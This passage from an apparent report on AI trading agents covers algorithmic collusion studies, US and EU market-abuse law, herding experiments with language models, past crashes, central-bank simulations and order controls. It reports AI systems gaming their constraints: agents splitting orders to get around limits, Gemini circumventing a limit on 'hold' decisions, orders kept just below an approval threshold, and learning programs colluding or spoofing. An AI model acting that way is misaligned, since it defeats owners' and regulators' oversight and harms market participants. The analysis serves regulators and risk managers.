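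The programs developed this punishment without any reasoning about cheats. Early in training, aggressive orders earned the most because rivals were choosing at random. Once both programs traded aggressively, those orders earned little, and the programs lowered their estimates of what such orders would earn. They then learned that restraint earned more after a moderate price move. When both held back, the next move was also moderate, which reinforced the pattern. After a large move, aggressive trading remained the better choice.

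When there is much more noise trading, programs can't use the price to monitor a rival. Collusion still emerged, because the programs all learned to undervalue large orders. If a program places a large buy order just as noise traders are buying heavily, it pays a high price and may lose a lot. It then sharply lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops placing it, so the estimate is never corrected. If the noise traders happen to be selling, the program makes an unusually large profit and overestimates the order's value, but it keeps placing the order, and further results bring the estimate back down.

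Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect on the programs. Noise affects large orders most, so the programs give up on too many of them. Each program becomes too cautious and benefits from the other's caution. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a period, the other did not respond, which rules out punishment as the cause.

Dou and colleagues call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through shared error "artificial stupidity". More noise weakens the first but strengthens the second, so collusion is greatest when noise is very low or very high. Both kinds make markets less liquid and prices less accurate.

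In the market with little noise, each speculator earned about 54 units per period, all of it from the investors who ignored news. Based on the 10% figure above, only about 5 of those units came from collusion. The speculators would have earned the rest under competition because they knew the asset's value.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say that their programs have no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest against the shared error, where neither program responds to the other. It is weaker against the punishment pattern, which has the same effect as an agreement because it makes competing costly. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour and profits, and acknowledge that this differs from the legal definition.

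### How far the result reaches

The programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle into stable strategies. If each period were one trading day, with one new option a day, even 20 million periods would take about 79,000 years of trading. At one period a second during US stock market hours, learning would take between about three years and more than 8,000. Dou and colleagues respond that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them with real money.

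Simulation solves the problem of time, but the programs in the study learned together in one market. If two hedge funds trained their programs separately, the programs would first trade against each other in live markets, and neither would have learned to recognise the other's punishments. The shared error seems more likely than collusion through punishment to persist under separate training, because each program could learn excessive caution from noise alone.

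The route to collusion also depends on how much noise trading the market has. In the low-noise version, the noise trader's typical order was less than 0.1% of the size of a speculator's. As noise trading increased, punishment became uncommon well before the two traders' orders were similar in size. Real markets have a lot of trading unrelated to an asset's value, so collusion through shared error is probably more realistic than collusion through punishment.

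The main results involve only two speculators, both of whom know the asset's value perfectly. When Dou and colleagues increased the number to nine, collusion weakened, even though the reward for it grows with more speculators. By the model's formulas, a perfect cartel of nine would earn about 2.8 times the competitive profit. A heavily traded share attracts far more than nine informed traders, but a small token or an obscure option may not.

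More capable learners would not necessarily compete harder, since giving the programs a longer history strengthened collusion through punishment. Dou and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and leave tests with more advanced learning methods to future work.

A typical trading agent built on a language model does not update its model after each trade, so it cannot go through the learning process described above. It may not need to, because the model was trained on text about cartels, price wars and retaliation. Margolin cites *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) for the finding that pricing agents can independently arrive at prices above the competitive level, and that changes to their prompts affect how much they collude. Those agents set prices for products, where a seller can usually see a rival's price directly, whereas a trader in a stock market has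 to infer a rival's orders from a noisy price.

The evidence therefore supports two separate claims. Simple learners can collude without communicating in a simulated financial market, and at least one language model will sometimes help manipulate a price when asked. Neither study shows language-model agents spontaneously forming a cartel in a real stock, options or crypto market. (Agents that buy and sell together because they share a model or data may not be colluding at all.)

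### Intent in US law, effects in EU law

Intent is central to the main US bans on manipulation. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell analyse on LexBlog what this means for agents in futures and other commodity markets. The Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel" before execution. Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, bans the intentional or reckless use of manipulative schemes. Rule 180.2 bans direct price manipulation, which requires a specific intent to create an artificial price. Many fraud and manipulation cases involving shares also require scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind.

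Investigators can look for intent in the design of a fixed algorithm. In 2015 a US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with computer programs, after the programmer testified that Coscia had wanted decoy orders. If an agent discovers the same tactic from a general instruction to make money, investigators may find no such request. The agent that places the misleading orders is not a legal person, and its owner may never have considered spoofing.

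In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded regulated firms in Letter 24-17 that existing rules apply when they use AI. According to lawyers at Husch Blackwell, the letter did not explain how the intent requirements for spoofing and manipulation apply to autonomous systems. The CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms, but the lawyers think it is unclear how those precedents would apply to an agent that places and withdraws orders by its own logic.

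The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effects. Orders can count as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A trader can defend an order by showing that it was placed for legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. A regulator does not generally have to show intent to impose an administrative penalty, though intent still matters in criminal cases.

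| Conduct by an agent | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insider dealing | A person must trade while aware of the information and have a guilty state of mind | A person must possess and use inside information; courts presume that someone who had it used it |
| Spoofing | Someone must intend to cancel the orders when placing them | Misleading orders can be enough, even without proof of intent |
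| Collusion without communication | Antitrust law requires an agreement | Competition law requires an agreement or a concerted practice |

An agent that taught itself to spoof would therefore be easier to pursue in the EU. That advantage largely disappears for the silent collusion that Dou and colleagues describe. Their speculators place genuine orders, just smaller ones than they would under competition, and a small genuine order is hard to call a false signal. Antitrust enforcers can't easily act against such collusion either because, as Dou and colleagues point out, they look for communication or evidence of shared intent.

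### Proposed answers and their weaknesses

One proposal would hold people liable for deploying agents recklessly. An owner who gives an agent broad freedom despite clear warnings that it might manipulate prices could be at fault without intending any particular trade. Rule 180.1 already covers recklessness, so this approach needs no new offence in commodity markets. It fits spoofing poorly, however, because the statute requires an intent to cancel the order. Recklessness also means more than carelessness, and a retail customer may not know that an ordinary profit goal could lead to manipulation. Published tests may gradually make ignorance a weaker excuse, at least for professional firms.

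If liability rests on a failure to supervise an agent, investigators don't need to establish what anyone intended. They would ask whether the firm tested the agent, monitored its orders and acted on warning signs. The AFM holds that firms remain fully accountable for self-learning models and should prevent the models from exploiting loopholes in their objectives. Hall similarly argues that a manager who chooses a model too complex to explain, when a simpler one was available, is responsible for any harm caused by the difference between the two.

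This approach is weak because even good supervision may not reveal collusion. A supervisor at one firm would see a program placing cautious, profitable orders but could not tell that a rival's program was doing the same. An individual with a crypto wallet also usually lacks the formal supervisory duties that regulated firms have. Responsibility may be even harder to assign when one company builds the agent, another connects it to the market and a customer sets its goal. A broker's terms can make the customer responsible for the agent's losses, but they cannot create the intent that an offence requires.

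The US could instead follow the EU and ban orders that have a misleading effect, which would remove the need to prove intent behind an agent's spoofing. But such a ban could also catch honest traders, who cancel orders all the time. A market maker withdraws thousands of offers as prices change, and some of those offers will have misled someone. A defence for traders with legitimate reasons helps, but when the trader is an agent, the defence may depend on the agent's own written reasoning. Shkolnikov warns that the reasons a model gives after a choice may have played no part in causing it.

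Better monitoring could reduce the need to settle these questions in court. Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run their own AI agents to collect anonymised data from many firms and look for signs of collusion. Such a system might detect punishment, because rivals suddenly trade more aggressively after an unusual price move. Shared errors would be much harder to detect because they produce no such reaction. To recognise excessive caution, the regulator would have to know what each trader knew about the asset's value.

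Another option is to limit what trading programs can remember. In the simulations, removing the last price from their memory eliminated collusion through punishment. But Dou and colleagues warn that restricting a program's memory or complexity could worsen the learning error that makes programs too cautious, and so replace one kind of collusion with the other.

An owner can reduce the risk of insider dealing by keeping confidential information away from the agent. Banks already separate staff who advise on takeovers from those who trade, and they can restrict an agent's access to email and files in the same way. These restrictions won't stop a tip that arrives in an ordinary message without being marked confidential, and a team of agents can pass it on as a recommendation without mentioning its source.

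## What happens when many agents react alike

Agents can move a price together without colluding. If a thousand of them run on the same model and read the same headline, they may all sell within a few minutes. Each sale may be lawful and even sensible, and a supervisor who checked any one account would find nothing wrong. Central banks worry about the combined effect, because enough similar orders can start a fall in prices that prompts more selling.

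### From shared inputs to forced selling

The loop starts with something the agents share, such as a language model, a news feed or the wording of a prompt. In the Hyperliquid fleet described earlier, the coins that the prompt happened to list influenced which ones the agents traded, even though the agents had different owners. A supplier that updates its model can also change at once the behaviour of every agent that uses it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of an industry workshop were studying this dependence, including how little firms can see of a supplier's model design and update schedule.

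Agents with the same inputs may place similar orders. If most of them sell, the price falls until buyers step in. The fall leaves some leveraged traders short of margin, and their forced sales lower the price again. Agents that sell when the price falls then add to the selling.

How far the price falls depends on how much selling each fall forces and how much selling the market can absorb. Suppose each 1% fall forces $50 million of sales, and it takes $100 million of sales to push the price down by 1%. Each 1% fall then causes a further fall of 0.5%. If the agents' own orders lower the price by 2%, forced selling adds 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total approaches 4%. More generally, if each 1% fall causes a further fall of *g*%, an initial fall of *F* grows to

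*F* / (1 − *g*).

Now suppose borrowing stays the same but nervous buyers withdraw, so that $50 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. Then *g* is 1, the formula no longer applies, and the price keeps falling until buyers return or no leveraged positions are left to close.

The crypto liquidations of October 2025 followed this pattern after a tariff announcement, so the loop can run without any AI. Agents could make the first push larger or the later ones faster. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), cited in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), argue that AI will probably make crises more intense because it responds to shocks so quickly. Agents built on language models are slow compared with other trading software, but they can still trade at the same time if they run on the same schedule. If 10,000 agents start when the stock market opens at 9:30 and each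 takes four minutes to decide, their orders arrive at about 9:34.

### The arithmetic of correlated orders

Suppose *n* agents each place one order, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative. Each order has a variance of *s*², and any two orders have a correlation of *r*. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², so the variance of total demand is

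*ns*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The standard deviation, which is the square root of this variance, measures how large the imbalance between buying and selling typically gets. For 100 agents, it is 10*s* if their orders are unrelated and about 71*s* if *r* is 0.5.

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation, 100 agents | Standard deviation, 10,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10*s* | 100*s* |
| 0.01 | 14*s* | 1,005*s* |
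| 0.1 | 33*s* | 3,164*s* |
| 0.5 | 71*s* | 7,071*s* |
| 1 | 100*s* | 10,000*s* |

With 10,000 agents, a correlation of 0.01 makes the typical imbalance ten times as large as it would be if the agents were independent. A correlation that small would be very hard to detect by comparing any two agents' records.

The effect on the price can be large in a thin market. The bigger of the two crypto pools from the earlier example holds $500,000 of stablecoin. If *s* is $1,000 and the agents are independent, a typical imbalance towards buying is $10,000, which raises the pool's quoted price by about 4%. At a correlation of 0.5, the typical imbalance is about $71,000, which raises the price by 30%.

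If each order is split into a part that all the agents share and a part that is the agent's own, *r* can be interpreted as the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. If the 100 agents were divided equally between two models, with a correlation of 0.5 within each half and none between the halves, the standard deviation would fall from 71*s* to about 50*s*. With ten such models it would be about 23*s*.

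The formula assumes that *r* stays the same from day to day, and it probably doesn't. On a quiet day, agents may be looking at different companies and news, but when one story dominates, such as a war or a tariff, they all read about it. A correlation measured in calm markets could therefore be much too low for a crisis.

There is no good public estimate of *r* for trading agents in a real market, and the evidence from small tests conflicts. In the fake-headline test described earlier, models from three companies all sold their whole position, which suggests that using different suppliers doesn't guarantee different reactions. But in Alpha Arena, six models with the same data and instructions often traded in opposite directions.

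### Herding and independent reactions

In economics, herding means setting aside private information to follow what other traders are doing, though people often use the word for any rush in one direction. Hansen and Lee distinguish herding in the economic sense from what Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) called "spurious herding", in which many traders' information happens to coincide.

If 1,000 agents read that a drug company's main trial has failed and all of them sell, they are reacting independently to the same news, and each would have sold even if none of the others had. An agent is herding if its own research suggests the trial went well, but it sells because it sees the price falling and assumes that other sellers know something. A trader whose broker liquidates a position is doing neither, because the broker sells whatever the trader believes.

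Herding and shared errors need different remedies. Hiding recent trades from agents would stop them from herding, but it would not stop 1,000 agents from misreading the same press release. Preventing that requires giving the agents different models or different sources. The two problems can be hard to tell apart in market data because both appear as a burst of selling, so researchers use experiments in which they control what each trader knows.

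Similar reactions aren't always harmful. If the trial really failed, the shares are worth less, and fast selling gets the price to the right level sooner. Similar reactions become dangerous when they are mistaken or set off enough forced selling to push the price well below the right level.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented crash of this kind happened on 6 May 2010. US share indices were already down about 4% because of worries over European government debt. In mid-afternoon they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. SEC and CFTC staff reconstructed the day in their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September.

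At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Earlier that year, it had sold a similar number over more than five hours, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

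High-frequency trading firms were among the first buyers. They rarely hold large positions for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce the position they had built up. They also traded heavily with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, and because the fund's program set its pace by volume, the program sold faster. Meanwhile, offers to buy E-minis shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

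At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and then began to rise.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms' trading systems were designed to pause after an unusual price move so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. Prices moved unusually across the market, so many of these systems paused at about the same time. Other firms kept trading but offered much worse prices. With so few real offers left, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to trade on. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their values minutes earlier, including some at a cent or less and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

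The crash is evidence about the loop rather than about AI, since no language model was involved and the fund's program was very simple. It shows that automated systems can drain a very liquid market in minutes, even when their owners share no model or goal. The pauses are the clearest case of independent but similar reactions, because it was prudent for each firm to stop trading, but together the firms removed the buyers that everyone needed.

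It doesn't tell us whether today's agents would make such a day better or worse. An agent that had been asked to hedge a portfolio might have noticed the collapsing price and waited, which the fund's program could not do. It might also have hurried to sell before the price fell further. Hansen and Lee include the 2010 crash in a list of episodes that illustrate human irrationality, next to the Dutch tulip mania, but the official account fits that description poorly. (There is also a later addition to the story. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing E-minis, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed is disputed.)

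### The false tariff post of 7 April 2025

In early April 2025, share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. On Monday 7 April, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, about a possible 90-day pause in the tariffs, and he said the president would decide. Shortly after 10 a.m. in New York, accounts on X posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters sent it to its clients, citing CNBC.

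The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% that morning. Within minutes of the post, it was briefly up 3.4%. The White House then called the report fake news, most of the gain disappeared, and the index ended the day 0.2% lower.

Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs, with China excluded, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5%. The traders who bought on Monday were therefore not far wrong about how much such news would lift share prices, but they were wrong to believe the report. Anyone who looked for a second source would have found one that had copied the first.

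The headline alone was a good enough reason to buy, so traders did not have to follow each other for this to happen. Some probably did buy just because the price was jumping. Public data don't separate the two groups or show how much of the buying came from software that reads headlines rather than from people watching television, so the episode provides little evidence of how AI agents behaved. It shows how much money a single unchecked claim can move when everyone relies on the same few feeds, and the earlier tests with fake headlines suggest that AI agents would also have treated the claim as true.

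### Do language models herd?

Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System writing in a personal capacity, tested herding in its narrow sense. They repeated an experiment by Cipriani and Guarino (2009), using language models as the traders instead of the original 32 financial professionals.

The experiment has a single asset, which is worth 50 unless an "information event" occurs, in which case it is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. After an event, an informed trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the price and the history of trades. Before learning the signal's colour, each one chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing for each colour. One trader is then picked to trade, and a market maker updates the price.

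Traders are using their private signal if they would buy on white and sell on blue, and are herding if they would buy on either colour after a run of purchases.

The economists ran 32 AI agents on each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro) and averaged the results. In one version, everyone knows that an event has happened. In the other, the event has a 15% chance of happening, and the market maker never finds out whether it did. The table leaves out several other responses, such as trading on only one of the two signals or refusing to trade.

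| Version and traders | Followed the private signal | Herded | Traded against the trend whatever the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event certain, humans | 46% | 5% | 9% |
| Event certain, AI | 61% | 0% | 9% |
| Event uncertain, humans | 51% | 6% | 2% |
| Event uncertain, AI | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Event uncertain, AI with guidance on maximising profit | 19% | 47% | 7% |

The models never herded in the first four rows, and Hansen and Lee conclude that AI-guided trading could lead to fewer price bubbles. The last row makes the evidence look less reassuring.

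When the event is uncertain, herding can be the most profitable choice. An informed trader knows that an event has happened, and that each earlier trade had a 95% chance of coming from another informed trader. The market maker puts that chance at only about 14%, because there may have been no event at all. The remaining trades are noise, equally likely to be a purchase, a sale or nothing. If *m* is the chance that a trade was informed, a purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by

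(0.7*m* + (1 − *m*)/3) / (0.3*m* + (1 − *m*)/3).

That is about 2.26 for the informed trader and 1.17 for the market maker, so the price rises too slowly. In one session there had been four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade, or three net purchases, and the market maker's price was 62. For the informed trader, the three net purchases raised the odds to about 11.5 to 1, making the asset worth about 92 on average. A good signal raises this to 96 and a bad one lowers it only to 83, so buying is the better choice with either signal.

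Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed this because it used only the signal's accuracy to value the asset, at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, and so planned to sell on blue. The four models never herded, although herding would have been the best choice in 37% of their decisions. The human professionals also failed to herd in most of the cases where it was the best choice.

The models avoided herding because they ignored useful evidence, which a better reasoner would use. When the economists added guidance on how to make profit-maximising decisions, the agents herded in nearly half of their decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents similar guidance. All four models are old, and a current one might work out the profit-maximising decision without guidance. Hansen and Lee caution that results from these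 models may not carry over to later generations.

Profitable herding can make prices more accurate because traders draw on what others know. But a trader who buys despite a bad signal in the example above will still be wrong 17% of the time. If everyone would buy whichever signal they received, further purchases no longer reveal what the buyers know.

The experiment's design also rules out most independent but similar reactions, because each trader's signal has its own errors. If 100 agents each follow a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but if they all follow the same signal, they are all wrong 30% of the time. With a shared signal, the same models that scored 97% for following their own information would place nearly identical orders, so a low rate of herding is compatible with a very high *r*.

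One variation hints at where shared errors could come from. The economists replaced white and blue with green and red. When green meant good news, the agents followed their signals 99% of the time. When red meant good news, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents traded exactly the wrong way round. Models trained on similar text may have similar habits of this kind, and real market data will sometimes trigger them. (In China, share-price displays use red for gains.)

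### Simulated runs at the European Central Bank

Researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) compared language models with programs trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method described in the previous section. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that, in some scenarios, the reinforcement-learning agents acted together in a way that resembled a bank run. The language-model agents were less coordinated but less predictable. Given identical instructions, they often formed different assumptions about how the market would behave, especially when economic uncertainty was moderate.

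The ECB researchers linked part of the run-like behaviour to agents avoiding risk after bad outcomes. Suppose a program keeps its money in a fund while others withdraw, and takes a heavy loss. It lowers its estimate of what staying is worth and leaves early next time. If it never stays again, it never learns that staying is usually fine. Other programs with the same history will do the same, and each early exit gives the rest more reason to leave, which can empty the fund. A similar learning error made trading programs too cautious in the collusion study, although their shared caution raised profits there.

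Much of the apparent conflict between the Federal Reserve finding that AI calms markets and the ECB finding that it can cause runs comes from studying different kinds of AI. The runs occurred with programs that learn from their own losses, while Hansen and Lee at the Federal Reserve used language models, which do not retrain between trades. The two studies partly agree on language models, since neither found them following each other closely.

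The tasks differ too. In the herding experiment, an agent's profit depends on the asset's value and the price it pays, and later traders cannot reduce that profit. In a run, what an agent loses by staying depends on how many others leave, so expecting withdrawals can be enough to justify withdrawing, even for an agent that never imitates anyone.

The language models gave almost the same answers in the uncertain version of the Federal Reserve experiment, but their answers varied widely in the ECB's experiment. A likely reason is that a signal with a stated accuracy of 70% allows a simple calculation, while predicting how a market will respond to moderately bad news requires a guess. If so, agents would react most alike when the news is clear, as with the false tariff post, and differ more when it is ambiguous. Different reactions tend to offset each other, although the ECB researchers warn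 that widely diverging expectations could also be destabilising.

### Project Logos

Neither study put language-model agents into a market with realistic portfolios and constraints. Project Logos is meant to come closer to those conditions. The London and Eurosystem centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are running it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

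According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will build a simulated financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers. Other managers will follow fixed rules as a baseline. The researchers want to see how the language models interpret information, allocate their money and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make the managers' decisions more or less correlated. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* poster, they will also study whether agents amplify shocks under stress, and will test ways to change the agents' behaviour.

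A baseline of fixed rules is valuable because rule-based funds can also sell together. If ten funds must all cut their holdings when volatility rises, they will do so at the same time even without AI. Policymakers need to know how much language models add to that. The project could also vary one cause at a time, which nobody can do in a live market. For example, it could give all the managers the same model but different news.

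The project has no results yet. BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026, and it was still under way in late November. It is meant to produce a proof of concept and a report. The simulated managers will trade only against others that the researchers have built, so even a clear result won't show how agents behave alongside real hedge funds and frightened savers.

### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has grown more concerned over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of its Financial Policy Committee told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall named herding as a possible future risk.

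Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, but wrote that the risks from advanced AI were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding. Constantin's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reported that by the end of June, Breeden was warning that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that they might need new regulation.

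Hall returned to the subject in a November 2026 speech, saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The threat to liquidity is the easiest to overlook. In the loop described above, a market becomes unstable when buyers withdraw, even if nobody sells more. If agents all stop trading at the same moment, as the firms' systems did in 2010, they could therefore do as much harm as if they all sold.

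The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee met on 19 November, and its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) appeared a week later. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank's November assessment of financial stability. The committee judged that firms still made limited use of agents in systemically important financial functions, meaning those whose failure could damage the wider system. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence.

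This is a reasonable reading of the evidence. The October survey found few British firms using agents for sensitive tasks such as trading, and neither of the two market episodes above shows AI agents causing a crash. The case for acting early is that this could change quickly. A firm that already uses an agent to prepare orders could change a permission to let it send them, and many firms could do so in the same year if their competitors seemed to be profiting.

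The assessment also warns that widespread use of agents outside trading firms could speed up movements of deposits as well as investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. If a million savers had agents that looked for the safest bank each night, a rumour about one bank could lead the agents to move the savers' deposits out by morning. The bank would then have to sell assets to pay the savers, adding forced selling to the markets where other agents trade.

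Business Quarter reports that the effects of many agents reacting alike could arise even if every system works as its owner intended. A firm that tests its own agent thoroughly can still miss the problem, because it cannot see how many other firms' agents would place the same order.

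## Order checks, loss limits and trading halts

A firm can limit what its own agent sends to the market, even though it cannot see how other firms' agents will react. An order can be subject to up to six controls: the agent's own permissions, a person's approval, the broker's pre-trade controls, the exchange's price limits, the firm's kill switch and, if the whole market is falling, a circuit breaker. The agent's owner sets the permissions and decides whether to require approval, while law and exchange rules govern most of the rest. Zhu and Cai say controls should be in proportion to an agent's trading authority. They add that a working connection to a broker is not evidence that an agent can use it safely.

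### Limits set by the owner

Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000 and three limits. No order may exceed $2,500 or be priced more than 3% away from the last trade. If the account loses 5% in a day, the software sells everything and stops the agent until the next day. Ordinary code between the model and the broker enforces these limits, because a model can break a limit that appears only in its prompt.

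The agent is trying to buy a share that last traded at $50, so the price band runs from $48.50 to $51.50. The code also rejects market orders, because they don't specify a price to check.

| Order | Value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 40 shares at up to $50.50 | $2,020 | Passes |
| Buy 400 shares at up to $50.50 | $20,200 | Fails the $2,500 cap |
| Buy 40 shares at up to $55 | $2,200 | Fails the 3% band |
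| Buy 40 shares at any price | Unknown | Fails, because it states no price |
| Buy 40 shares at up to $50, five times in a row | $2,000 each | All five pass |

The checks catch an extra zero and an absurd price, but not the case in the last row, where the agent puts the whole account into one company. They also do not assess the reason for a trade, so an order based on a fake headline passes as easily as any other.

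The agent might also get around a rejection by splitting the order, much as Gemini got around Nof1's limit on "hold" decisions. Professional firms' programs routinely split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, expects firms to apply value or volume limits to both. For the agent in the example, the equivalent is a cap on its total holding of each share.

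### Why the stop does not cap the loss

Say the five orders went through and the agent holds 200 shares at $50. If the price falls to $47.50 during the day, the account is down $500, the stop triggers, and the shares sell for about $47.50 each.

Now suppose the price is still $50 at the close, the company reports terrible results that evening, and the share opens at $40 the next morning. Nobody traded at $47.50, so by the time the stop can trigger a sale, the account has lost $2,000, four times the limit. If the agent had borrowed another $10,000 and held 400 shares, the loss would be $4,000.

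The other two limits can then block or slow the sale. If the price band still uses the previous close of $50, it rejects any sale below $48.50, and nobody will pay that much. Even with an updated band, the $2,500 cap allows the agent to sell only 62 shares at a time, so it needs four orders to sell its whole position. Owners should therefore test the limits together, including on a day when the price has moved sharply.

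A limit on the size of the position works better against jumps. If the owner will accept a loss of *L* and wants to survive a sudden fall of *g*, the position should be no larger than

*L*/*g*.

To keep the loss from a 20% fall to $500, the holding can be worth at most $2,500. The owner in the example had the right number but applied it to each order instead of to the whole holding. The agent could also buy two put options with a strike price of $47.50, which would let it sell all 200 shares at that price however far they fell. Until the options expired, it could then lose at most $500 plus their cost.

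A daily limit also resets every morning. Under a 5% daily limit, an agent that loses 5% on each of ten trading days loses about 40% of the account without exceeding the limit, so the owner also needs a limit on the total loss.

### Asking a person first

A reviewer may not be able to keep up with an agent that trades often, even though many owners would feel safer approving each trade. If an agent proposes 400 trades a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the reviews take six hours and 40 minutes without a break, ten minutes longer than the main US trading session. A minute is enough to notice an extra zero, but probably not to check whether a headline is true. Proposals also tend to arrive in bursts. If 100 arrive just after the market opens, the last one waits more than an hour and a half, and its price will be out of date.

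In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. She was talking about agents that shop and make payments as well as those that trade, and she gave no figures. Her point holds for agents that trade often, because they place more orders than people can review. But human approval can still work for an agent that makes a few large decisions. For example, an investment committee that receives one portfolio memo a quarter, from a system like the one Ang and colleagues describe, can take a whole day to review it.

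An agent that trades often could ask for approval only in unusual cases, such as a first purchase of an asset, an order above $1,000 or any sale of options. If 20 of the 400 proposals need approval, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each would finish in an hour and 40 minutes. Only the automatic limits would then apply to the other 380, and the agent may learn from rejections to keep its orders just below $1,000.

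ESMA says the EU's rules on algorithmic trading apply if a program sets an order's price, size or timing, even if a trader authorises every order. The rules do not cover a program that only points out an opportunity, provided no algorithm carries out the trade. Of the four degrees of delegated authority described earlier, only advice can fall outside the rules.

### What brokers and trading firms must check

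In the US, brokers have the main duty to check orders. SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) covers any broker that trades directly on an exchange or gives customers access to one. The broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders outside appropriate price or size limits, and apparent duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its financial controls, so an agent's owner or developer cannot loosen them.

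The rule sets no figures, and it is meant to limit the broker's financial exposure rather than the customer's losses. If a customer has paid for the shares in full, the agent can lose all $10,000 without endangering the broker. The three limits in the example are therefore the owner's responsibility unless the broker chooses to offer them. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the US House of Representatives asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended funding limits, order-size limits or approval procedures for retail customers' agents.

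A control can miss dangerous orders, as Knight Capital's price cap did with orders that had arrived before the market opened. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports similar faults at other brokers. Some set unreasonable limits for their business, left certain types of order out of their price checks, or relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. FINRA also recommends a fallback source for reference prices, which would help with the stale price band in the example.

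On 11 June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, which generally stops an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Sidley, a law firm, considers this potentially one of the most significant changes to US share trading in two decades (*SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*, 2026). The proposal would barely affect these checks. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, its amendments to Rule 15c3-5 would only bring that rule's wording into line with the repeal. If the repeal goes through, an agent's own price limit will matter more.

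In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, regulates investment firms that use algorithmic trading as well as the market access they give to clients. Orders that clients send through a firm's direct connection must also pass the firm's checks, and only the firm may change the limits.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks before an order | Credit or capital limits, price and size limits, a check for duplicates | Price collars, maximum order value and volume, message limits, a cap on repeated executions |
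| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades | Staff monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Emergency stop | Not mentioned | The firm must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Tests before launch | Not specified | Required, in an environment separate from live trading |
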